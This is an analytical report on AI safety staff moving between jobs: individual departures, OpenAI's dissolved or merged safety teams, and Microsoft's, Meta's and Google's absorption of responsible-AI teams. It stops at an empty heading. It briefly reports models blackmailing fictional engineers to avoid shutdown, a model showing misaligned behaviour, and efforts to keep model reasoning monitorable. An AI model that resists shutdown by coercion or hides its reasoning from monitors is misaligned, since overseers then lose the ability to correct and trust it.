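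Even a perfect comparison between fellows and waitlisted applicants would mainly measure the effect of MATS. To find out whether competitive hiring drew people away, researchers would also have to ask people in capabilities jobs whether they had turned down safety offers, and what each job paid. If most had turned down a safety job that paid $200,000 less, it would be much harder to argue that pay didn't matter.

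The timing of moves would provide another test. If competitive hiring pulls people out of safety work, moves to capabilities work should have become more common in the months after Meta's recruiting drive of mid-2025, especially among people who had trained large models, whom the companies wanted most. Moves by people in governance or theory should have changed much less. An equal rise in all these groups would suggest another cause, such as a loss of grant funding or a change in beliefs about the risks.

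## Do established safety researchers leave for capabilities jobs?

Some do, but few of the documented departures were for capabilities jobs. There seems to be no dataset on established safety researchers comparable to the MATS career data, so the evidence consists of individual moves that the press reported or the researchers announced themselves. The table lists 21 such moves by 19 people between 2024 and 2026, classified by the main aim of the new job. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which appears several times, is the team to which the company promised 20% of its computing power.

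| Person | Left | Old role | New role | Type of new job | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | April 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Founded an investment fund focused on AI | Neither | OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | April 2024 | OpenAI, governance research | AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit | Safety | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly |
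| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | OpenAI, co-led Superalignment | Founded Safe Superintelligence | Mixed | A new project that mattered to him personally |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | OpenAI, co-led Superalignment | Anthropic, alignment | Safety | Disagreed with OpenAI's priorities |
| Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jonathan Uesato | 2024 | OpenAI, long-term safety | Anthropic, alignment | Safety | None reported |
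| John Schulman | August 2024 | OpenAI, alignment lead | Anthropic, alignment | Safety | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on research |
| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | OpenAI, adviser on readiness for advanced AI | Independent policy research | Safety | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish |
| Lilian Weng | November 2024 | OpenAI, head of safety systems | Thinking Machines Lab | Capabilities (arguable) | Wanted something new after seven years |
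| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | OpenAI, safety policy | Eleos AI, a nonprofit on the welfare of AI systems | Neither | Culture had changed; thought she could do more outside |
| John Schulman | February 2025 | Anthropic, alignment | Thinking Machines Lab, chief scientist | Capabilities | Found the opportunity compelling |
| Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil | April 2025 | Epoch AI, research on AI trends (borderline) | Founded Mechanize | Capabilities | Wanted to speed up the automation of work |
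| Mikita Balesni | 2025 or 2026 | Apollo Research, a safety organisation | OpenAI, alignment | Safety | None reported |
| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | Anthropic, safety research | Planned to study poetry | Neither | Felt pressure to set aside what matters most |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | October 2026 | OpenAI, safety and alignment | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI dismissed them; the two sides disagree about why |
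| David Robinson | October 2026 | OpenAI, safety transparency | Unknown | Unknown | Thought OpenAI was moving too fast to be careful |

Of the 17 moves with a known destination, 8 were to other safety jobs, 5 were to capabilities jobs, and 3 were to neither. The remaining move was to Sutskever's company, which aims to build superintelligence and make it safe at the same time. Three of the five people who went into capabilities came from Epoch AI, which many people wouldn't count as a safety organisation. Without them, 2 of 14 moves were to capabilities jobs, both at the same start-up.

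### Weng, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab

Lilian Weng ran the OpenAI team responsible for making released models safe before taking a job at Thinking Machines Lab, the company of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The company trains models and sells tools for customising them. Safety isn't its main aim, though it says it wants to contribute to AI safety, for instance by sharing what it learns, so Weng's job there could be called a mix of safety and capabilities work.

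Weng joined OpenAI in 2018 to work on a robot hand, then helped build its applied research team, and started its safety systems team in 2023. She spent most of her seven years there on work other than safety, so her move is weaker evidence of a drain from safety work than the same move by someone who had only ever worked on alignment.

Weng has since moved again. Constantin (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*, reported that she stepped down in July 2026 because of stress and illness, then returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). That sounds like capabilities work, although a team could also study the subject mainly to keep it under control. Ramesh (2026), in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*, reported that she had been severely physically ill for months and chose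 OpenAI's structured environment over the pressure of a start-up. Working conditions are therefore a more likely explanation for her second move than a higher offer.

John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that OpenAI had not failed to support such research. Six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines, so he would be counted as staying in safety work at the end of 2024 but not the following spring.

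Schulman said he had found the new opportunity extremely compelling, the most direct statement of a pull by anyone in the table. He could have meant the research, the chance to work with old colleagues, the money, or all of these. In July 2025 investors valued Thinking Machines at $12 billion, so a 1% stake would have been worth $120 million on paper. But Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and led much of the work that turned its language models into ChatGPT, so he would probably have received the offer without any record in alignment.

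### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Three researchers left Epoch AI in April 2025 to found Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise office tasks. Its stated goal is the full automation of work. Building these simulations is clearly capabilities work, because companies buy them to make their models more capable.

The old job is harder to classify. Epoch is a nonprofit that measures trends in AI, such as how much computing power developers use to train models. People in safety and policy rely on its figures, and much of its money has come from a foundation that also funds a large share of safety research. But Epoch's main aim is to inform people about AI, whatever use they make of the information. OpenAI paid for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and could use it to track its own progress. By the definition used for the other moves, most of Epoch's work is neither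 safety work nor capabilities work.

The founders may not have changed their minds about AI risk. Besiroglu and Erdil had long been more sceptical of AI catastrophe than most people in the safety field, and Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI down. If they never thought of themselves as safety researchers, nobody lured them away from safety work. Any loss to safety was then of donations meant to reduce risk, which instead helped the three gain the expertise and reputation to start a capabilities company.

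Their announcement did not mention their own pay. It put the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the wages of everyone in the world, and argued that automating work would bring enormous economic growth and higher living standards. Someone who believes this would want to found Mechanize even without a rival offer, so the case provides little evidence about competitive hiring.

### Half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff

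The largest reported loss of safety staff from a single company was at OpenAI in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated, in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left by August. Nearly half had gone in well under a year. He said the departures were not coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up".

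Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, so he relied partly on what friends inside the company told him. The estimate also covers only people concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI. OpenAI had many others working on the safety of its existing products, whose departures could have followed a different pattern. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

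Goldman names ten people besides Kokotajlo who left but doesn't report where they went. At least six joined Anthropic: Leike, Schulman, Burns, Kirchner, Uesato and Todor Markov. The first five are known to have worked on alignment there, but Markov's team is less clear. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. The next jobs of the other three, Jeffrey Wu, Steven Bills and Yuri Burda, are harder to establish.

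So at least half of the ten stayed in alignment research when they left OpenAI. OpenAI lost much more than the field did, because researchers who do the same work at Anthropic are still in the field. Kokotajlo's estimate therefore mainly shows that many people no longer wanted to do alignment research at OpenAI, rather than that they switched to capabilities work.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, trains frontier models, and some critics think that any talented person who joins such a company helps it compete. That objection applies just as much to people who stayed at OpenAI, so it is about as strong whether or not a researcher moves between the two companies.

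### Pushed out or pulled away?

Competitive hiring pulls people away when another employer offers something better. People are also pushed out by a lack of resources, a disagreement with management, or dismissal.

Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI is the best-documented case of a safety researcher leaving because of problems at his employer. He said that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He also complained that his team lacked computing power. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interpreted his resignation and the end of his team as signs that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The feud within OpenAI over Sam Altman's firing may also have contributed to his departure.

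Leike's next job fits his explanation, because he went to Anthropic to continue the same research. A higher salary at OpenAI would not have given him the computing power or the priorities he wanted. In his case, competition between the companies helped safety research, which is the opposite of what critics fear. If no rival had been hiring alignment researchers, he might have had to stay on a team without enough resources or leave for a much smaller organisation.

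Other resignations were about the companies' conduct more broadly. In February 2026 at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in about a week, which Tech Brew (2026) called "loud quitting". Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a letter about several interconnected crises, of which AI was only one, and said he planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a newspaper article over plans to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She isn't in the table because she objected to the business model and her job was not clearly a safety job. Neither announced a move to a better-paid AI job.

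David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 was also a protest. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

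### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

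The three give a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story about an OpenAI model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, and say that they never knowingly went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Each case was different:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face hack. He says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR.
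- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

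Judging these accounts requires knowing what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, made much the same point. He didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but said that whether such a drastic step was justified depended crucially on the type of information.

A rival's offer did not cause the departures on either account, so the dispute matters less for the question of hiring. If one of the three now joins a capabilities team, that move will result from a dismissal. Their earlier careers are more informative. Korbak had worked at Anthropic and then at the British government's AI Security Institute, where Wang had led a team. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misaligned behaviour in models. All three then took safety jobs at OpenAI, so the company drew people away from a government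 institute and an independent organisation, but not away from safety work.

The dismissals could still lead other safety researchers to leave OpenAI or look for less sensitive jobs within it. The letter says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak up, and Wang warned that others who raise concerns could be dismissed next.

### Why nobody says it was the money

None of the 19 people in the table seems to have publicly given pay as a reason for leaving, although there is no reported explanation for Burns, Kirchner or Uesato. Nine people left after a dismissal or said they left because of problems at their employer or wider moral concerns. None of the five of them whose next step is known went into capabilities work. The people who did go into capabilities work talked about a new opportunity, a change after many years, or the benefits of automation.

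These explanations don't mention money, but that is only weak evidence that it didn't matter. A safety researcher who says she left for a bigger salary will lose the respect of many former colleagues, some of whom may be friends. Her new employer would also rather hear that she was excited by its research. She can avoid offending either by calling a job that pays three times as much "a compelling opportunity", which is also honest.

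Researchers who leave safety work may not know how much money influenced them. In the Roy model, a researcher stays in safety work if the most pay she would give up for it, $m$, is at least as large as the pay gap. Suppose her $m$ is $300,000 and a capabilities team offers her $200,000 more than she earns now, so she stays. Her company then refuses her requests for computing power, which makes her safety job less worthwhile and lowers her $m$ to $150,000. She now accepts the same offer. She would say she left because she couldn't do her research, which is correct, but she would have stayed without the offer, so neither cause alone explains her move.

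Fear of losing money also kept some people from saying what drove them to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. William Saunders, who left the Superalignment team in February 2024, at first answered "no comment" when asked why. Months later, he explained publicly that he feared OpenAI was building the Titanic of AI. Others who stayed silent at first may have had similar objections.

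Wealth can also make it easier to resign in protest. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reported that after Robinson resigned, some online commenters demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how much equity they own and have sold. The commenters were suggesting that people discover their principles once they are rich. Even if that is fair, it means that high pay let these people afford to leave, not that they left for money. The equity that keeps people at a company before it vests can therefore help them leave afterwards.

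### Loud resignations and quiet transfers

The table isn't a representative sample, because a resignation letter that accuses a famous company of recklessness gets more news coverage than a researcher's change of job title from alignment to post-training. Most people who leave for a better offer have no reason to publish an essay about it, and their new employer may prefer that they don't.

The effect on a list like this could be large. Suppose 100 safety researchers leave their jobs, of whom 20 resign in protest, 40 take other safety jobs and 40 take capabilities jobs. The press covers 16 of the protest resignations, 4 of the moves to safety jobs and 2 of the moves to capabilities jobs.

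| Type of departure | True number | Number in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Protest resignation | 20 | 16 |
| Move to another safety job | 40 | 4 |
| Move to a capabilities job | 40 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 22 |

In this invented example, a list compiled from the news would show 2 out of 22 people (9%) going into capabilities work, when the true figure was 40%. The 2 out of 14 in the real table could be too low for the same reason. It could also be too high, because a move that looks like a betrayal attracts attention. Mechanize was much more widely discussed than most start-ups of its size, partly because its founders came from Epoch.

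One way to reduce the bias is to look only at people so senior that journalists would have covered their departure whatever the reason. Five of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 clearly qualify: Sutskever, Leike, Schulman, Brundage and Weng. By the spring of 2025, Schulman and Weng were at Thinking Machines, Leike and Brundage were doing safety work, and Sutskever was doing both safety and capabilities work. Two out of 5 is a much higher share than 2 out of 14, but five people are far too few to estimate a rate. Leaders like Schulman and Weng also get offers that ordinary alignment researchers don't, and both had extensive experience outside safety.

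A better study would start from a list of safety researchers chosen without regard to whether they left. For example, researchers could take everyone who wrote a safety paper at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2023 and find out which team each of them is on now. That would catch unpublicized moves between companies and count the people who stayed. It would still miss many transfers within a company unless the researchers asked the authors directly.

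## What happened to the safety teams that OpenAI dissolved or merged?

Moves inside a company are the hardest to trace, and journalists have traced the most of them at OpenAI. Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI dissolved three safety teams (Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment) and placed its remaining safety teams under a research executive. The Financial Times reported that the company also disbanded its Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies.

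| Team | Purpose | Existed | People at the end | Last leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Learn to control AI smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world are ready for artificial general intelligence | Until October 2024 | Not reported | Miles Brundage |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | Joshua Achiam |
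| Safety systems | Make released models safe | Since 2023, merged in July 2026 | Not reported | Johannes Heidecke |
| Preparedness | Test models for catastrophic risks | Since 2023, status disputed since July 2026 | Not reported | Dylan Scandinaro |

A company that dissolves a safety team can move the team's members into capabilities work without competitive hiring, by reassigning them. Dissolving the team also makes them easier for other employers to recruit.

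### Superalignment

OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team computing power over four years, but the team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and within days Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike complained about "shiny products" after that report, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*.

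The team had already been losing people for months. On May 15, Fortune (2024) reproduced a post in which the AI critic Gary Marcus said four safety-focused people had left OpenAI in the last week or so. But one of them, William Saunders, had left Superalignment in February, and OpenAI had dismissed another member of the team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April. The closure can't have caused these early departures. It probably didn't cause Leike's resignation either, because his quarrel with OpenAI's leaders began before it. The departures may instead have led to the closure, since a research team that has lost both its leaders is easy to break up.

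OpenAI said it was integrating the group into its wider research. John Schulman took over its alignment work but left for Anthropic in August.

Two years later, Zico Kolter, the board's safety chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do, The Verge Today reported. "Some" could mean most of it or a single project, and Kolter had a reason to present OpenAI's record favourably. But Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, had also described staff continuing similar projects on other teams. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that the work didn't stop altogether.

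### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage announced his resignation and the end of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team's economic research went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage did not specify how OpenAI was redeploying the other staff. Research on how AI affects jobs and growth is mostly neither safety nor capabilities work, so moving it makes little difference to the balance between the two.

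Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, left after OpenAI dissolved her team, so in her case the closure could have been a cause. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she recalled in court that OpenAI had been very research-focused when she joined in 2021. She and a former board member testified that the push to bring products to market had compromised OpenAI's commitment to safety. If the closure did push her out, OpenAI lost a safety policy specialist to the nonprofit Eleos AI rather than to a capabilities team.

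The Mission Alignment team overlapped with the AGI Readiness team by about a month. Sam Altman announced on September 25, 2024, that Joshua Achiam would lead the new team. Mira Murati said the same day that she was leaving OpenAI, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

It is unclear how much of the Mission Alignment team's work was safety research. Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission, which would not require running experiments. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, describes a more technical purpose, ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Gizmodo wrote that the team seemed to be the successor to Superalignment, but it was less than a third as large. OpenAI had a separate alignment team, which Kolter listed among its safety groups three months after Mission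 Alignment closed.

Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had recently moved the team's seven employees to other teams, and that Achiam would become "chief futurist". OpenAI attributed the change to routine reorganisation. Its spokesperson told Ropek that the former members were doing similar work, but did not say where. This claim is reassuring only if their old work was safety work, and nobody outside the company can check the claim without names. Achiam told colleagues in July that he would leave OpenAI, after nine years of researching safety.

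### The merger of July 2026

The July merger changed who runs the safety teams but did not close them. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already vice president of research and head of alignment, was given the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who was leaving the company.

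Chen said the reason was coordination. OpenAI was training models faster and had shortened its release cycles, and he wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. That same week, the company released GPT-5.6, which OpenAI said showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

The merger was probably a smaller change than it sounds. Safety teams already reported to Chen by the spring, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which cites The Information. If so, safety had already lost its separate reporting line to top leadership, and the merger added Glaese between the safety teams and Chen. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put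 its safety organisation under a research lead.

By Kolter's count, about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in May. A new boss doesn't in itself change their daily work, and many may have had the same tasks in August as in June. Some probably didn't. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report from that month that the alignment teams for OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

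Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left. According to Stan, his work covered alignment, training methods that reward a model for following rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Zeff did not report why Heidecke left or name a new employer.

One anonymous source told Axios that people saw the summer's executive departures as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. If that included Heidecke, he was pushed out rather than hired away. But the departures ranged from the chief revenue officer to the head of ethics, so the source may not have had him in mind. Gizmodo considered whether OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to release products faster, but found no direct evidence that this led to his departure.

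### The three heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team works with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. The team has had at least three heads, each of whom moved to another job inside OpenAI.

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. The next year, OpenAI moved him to a different role in its research organisation, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a later head of the team, switched to healthcare applications in 2025, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI.

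By then, some of the authority over catastrophic risks lay with Sandhini Agarwal, who led an internal Safety Advisory Group. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", which included deciding which safeguards were necessary. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, the same month as Heidecke.

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, an example of frontier companies competing to hire for a safety job. He held the job for about six months. His next task was to study the potential effects of recursively self-improving AI, according to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report.

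Scandinaro's job, like Weng's new one on the same subject, could be safety or capabilities work, but the emphasis on effects suggests that Scandinaro is still in safety.

None of these three job changes seems to have resulted from a rival's offer. A study that counted only resignations would have missed all three, including the one clear move to product work.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

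In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI divided the team's work among existing groups, with different groups covering areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. The company described this as part of "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public. The news drew attention partly because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack only days before the reported change.

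OpenAI disputed the Financial Times report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

According to both accounts, separate people are in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity, the work continues, and Scandinaro is no longer head. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) mentioned staff cuts, but Engadget later apologised for inaccurate information in the article.

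OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework. On August 18 it said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Someone at OpenAI was therefore doing preparedness work, whatever their team was called.

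The remaining disagreement is over whether the people doing this work still form a team. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Preparedness had 20 members, and OpenAI put 8 under a cybersecurity lead, 8 under a biology lead and 4 under a lead for self-improvement, with all three leads reporting to Jain. The Financial Times could call that disbanding, because nobody below Jain is responsible for all 20 people. OpenAI could say the team survives, because the same people still work on the same risks under one head of safety.

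Engadget understood that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change to the team. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported. His explanation is hard to reconcile with Engadget's account, since replacing one manager would hardly need it, but he may also have been talking about the company's other reorganisations.

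OpenAI didn't mention a new head of Preparedness in its statement. Most likely, the company removed a layer of management and most of the staff kept working on the same subjects. If so, the change took few or no people out of safety work, but it left Jain to compare catastrophic risks across subjects on top of her other duties.

### Where the members went

The table covers 15 named people who belonged to one of these teams or led its work. It sorts them by their first known job after the team, or after the reorganisation for those who stayed. It leaves out Glaese because she came from outside the merged teams when she took them over.

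| Outcome | People | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Still doing safety work at OpenAI | Jain, Scandinaro (probably) | 2 |
| Doing safety work elsewhere | Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Brundage | 4 |
| Moved to capabilities or product work | Quiñonero Candela | 1 |
| Unknown | Mądry, Achiam, Heidecke, Agarwal, Saunders | 5 |
| None of these | Sutskever, Aschenbrenner, Campbell | 3 |

In the last row, Sutskever's new job combined safety and capabilities work, and the other two people went into neither. Mądry stayed in research at OpenAI, but his new role may have been in either safety or capabilities.

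The 15 known cases show little sign of a move into capabilities work. Only one person clearly left safety for product work, and four continued safety work at Anthropic or independently. But most of the 15 were leaders, whose moves make the news. Ordinary members are more likely to have stayed at OpenAI and taken whatever job it gave them next.

Many more than five people have unknown later jobs. Superalignment had about 25 people when it closed, and the news reports don't include later jobs for about 21 of them, everyone except Sutskever, Leike, Burns and Kirchner. Mission Alignment adds at least six more. With the original five, that makes about 32 of 42 people, or roughly three-quarters. The true number is higher, because this count leaves out the other members of AGI Readiness and Preparedness, and nobody has published the size of either team.

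We don't know what work 32 of the 42 people went on to do, so the share who moved into capabilities or product work could be anywhere from 1 in 42 (about 2%) to 33 in 42 (about 79%). If we accept OpenAI's assurance about "similar work" and count Mission Alignment as safety work, six of the 32 are accounted for, but the other 26 are still unknown.

One former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. The author lists of OpenAI's later safety papers would identify some of the Superalignment researchers who continued the work there. But a researcher whose name is missing could have moved to a product team or done safety research that OpenAI had not published.

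## Are people hired for safety put to work on products and capabilities?

Some people hired for safety are put to work on products and capabilities, but the cases from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic mostly show which department people moved to and rarely what they did there. Even a team that is still called a safety team may spend most of its time preparing a product for launch.

### The case for absorption

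The best argument for moving safety staff in with developers is that they can find problems while a model is still being trained. A separate team that receives the model shortly before release can report problems or suggest a filter, but by then it is expensive to change the training. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a similar reason in 2024 when he moved the Responsible AI teams from Google's general research division to DeepMind. He told staff in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted these teams "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

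Anthropic's experience supports the point about timing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family of models whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. The assessment found several problems, including the kind of misbehaviour seen when models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. But Anthropic did this with an alignment team that still exists, so a company can give safety staff the early access to models they need without breaking up their team.

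Another argument for putting safety staff on product teams is that their fixes are more likely to reach the product. A central team can only send a recommendation to a product manager, while an engineer on the product team can change the code. John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, took this view when he cut the company's ethics and society team in October 2022. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, he told members that the team was "evolving" to put more of its energy into individual product teams.

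Some safety researchers also think that capabilities researchers take the risks more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about those risks. If safety belongs to a separate team, everyone else can treat it as that team's problem. But one of the 80,000 Hours experts warned that capabilities researchers could also influence their safety colleagues.

### The case against absorption

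Former members of Microsoft's ethics and society team gave the most detailed case against leaving safety work to product teams. One of them told Platformer that product staff would read the company's AI principles and not know how to apply them. The team showed them how and wrote rules where none existed. Before Microsoft closed it, the team was also studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into all of the company's software. If each product team examines only its own product, nobody may notice a risk that comes from the model they all share.

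A product manager may also have different incentives from the company as a whole. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw that has a 10% chance of costing the company $50 million next year, and fixing it would delay a launch at a cost of $2 million. The expected loss from the flaw is $5 million, so the company should delay the launch. But if the manager's bonus depends on this year's launch, and she expects to be running another product next year, she loses more from the delay than from the flaw. An engineer who needs a good performance review from her then has a reason not to press for the fix. Having a separate manager would make it safer for the engineer to do so.

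Montgomery's explanation makes this worry more credible. He told the team that the pressure from Microsoft's top executives to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very very high", and that much of the team would move elsewhere because of it. An employee asked him to reconsider, since the team had always been concerned about the harm Microsoft's products could do to society. He declined because "the pressures remain the same". He gave speed as his first reason, and mentioned the benefits of working inside product teams only when staff asked whether their team would survive.

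However, a separate team can't necessarily stop a release either. In 2022 the same team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text. The team found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's work. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees said that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns. If the employees are right, the team was independent but had no authority. For safety staff, being able to delay a release probably matters more than being separate from the product teams.

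### Where four companies sent their staff

| Company | Change | Where people went |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2022 | Cut its ethics and society team to about 7 people | Most to other parts of Microsoft, in unreported jobs |
| Microsoft, March 2023 | Closed the team | Laid off |
| Meta, 2023 | Split up its Responsible AI team | Most to generative AI, others to AI infrastructure; Meta had laid some off earlier in the year |
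| Anthropic, March 2026 | Put three research teams into a new institute | Other safety and social research |
| Google, August 2026 (announced) | Moved about 90 people out of DeepMind | The department that runs policy and lobbying |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Reassigned more than 100 technical staff | From capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards |

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, all but about seven members moved to other jobs, which would be about 23 people if the team was still at its peak size. Microsoft laid off the rest five months later. The company kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, and said it was increasing its overall investment in responsibility work. According to Meyer's summary of the company's defence in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics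 layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023), Microsoft's product teams now had plenty of people accountable for putting its AI principles into practice. But Microsoft didn't say how much time these people spent on that work.

Microsoft's case is good evidence of how a company under competitive pressure treats a team that may slow it down. It is weaker evidence of how many safety staff end up making models more capable, because a philosopher who advises on image generators can't move to pretraining as easily as an alignment researcher can.

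Meta's case comes closer to capabilities work. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* reports that most of the team moved to the unit that builds Meta's generative AI, and others to the unit that runs its computing. A Meta spokesman said the staff in generative AI would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, and the change would let Meta "better scale to meet our future needs". Some of the staff in generative AI could have tested the new models for bias, which would still be safety work, while others could have made the models better at conversation.

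This was also at least the team's second move in about a year and a half. In June 2022, Meta (2022) announced that the Responsible AI organisation would join its Social Impact team, in a reorganisation that spread AI staff across the company. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* describes the 2023 split as a restructuring of "what remains" of the team after the layoffs. Those layoffs left Meta with fewer people doing safety work, even if every remaining member kept doing it.

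### Google's move in the opposite direction

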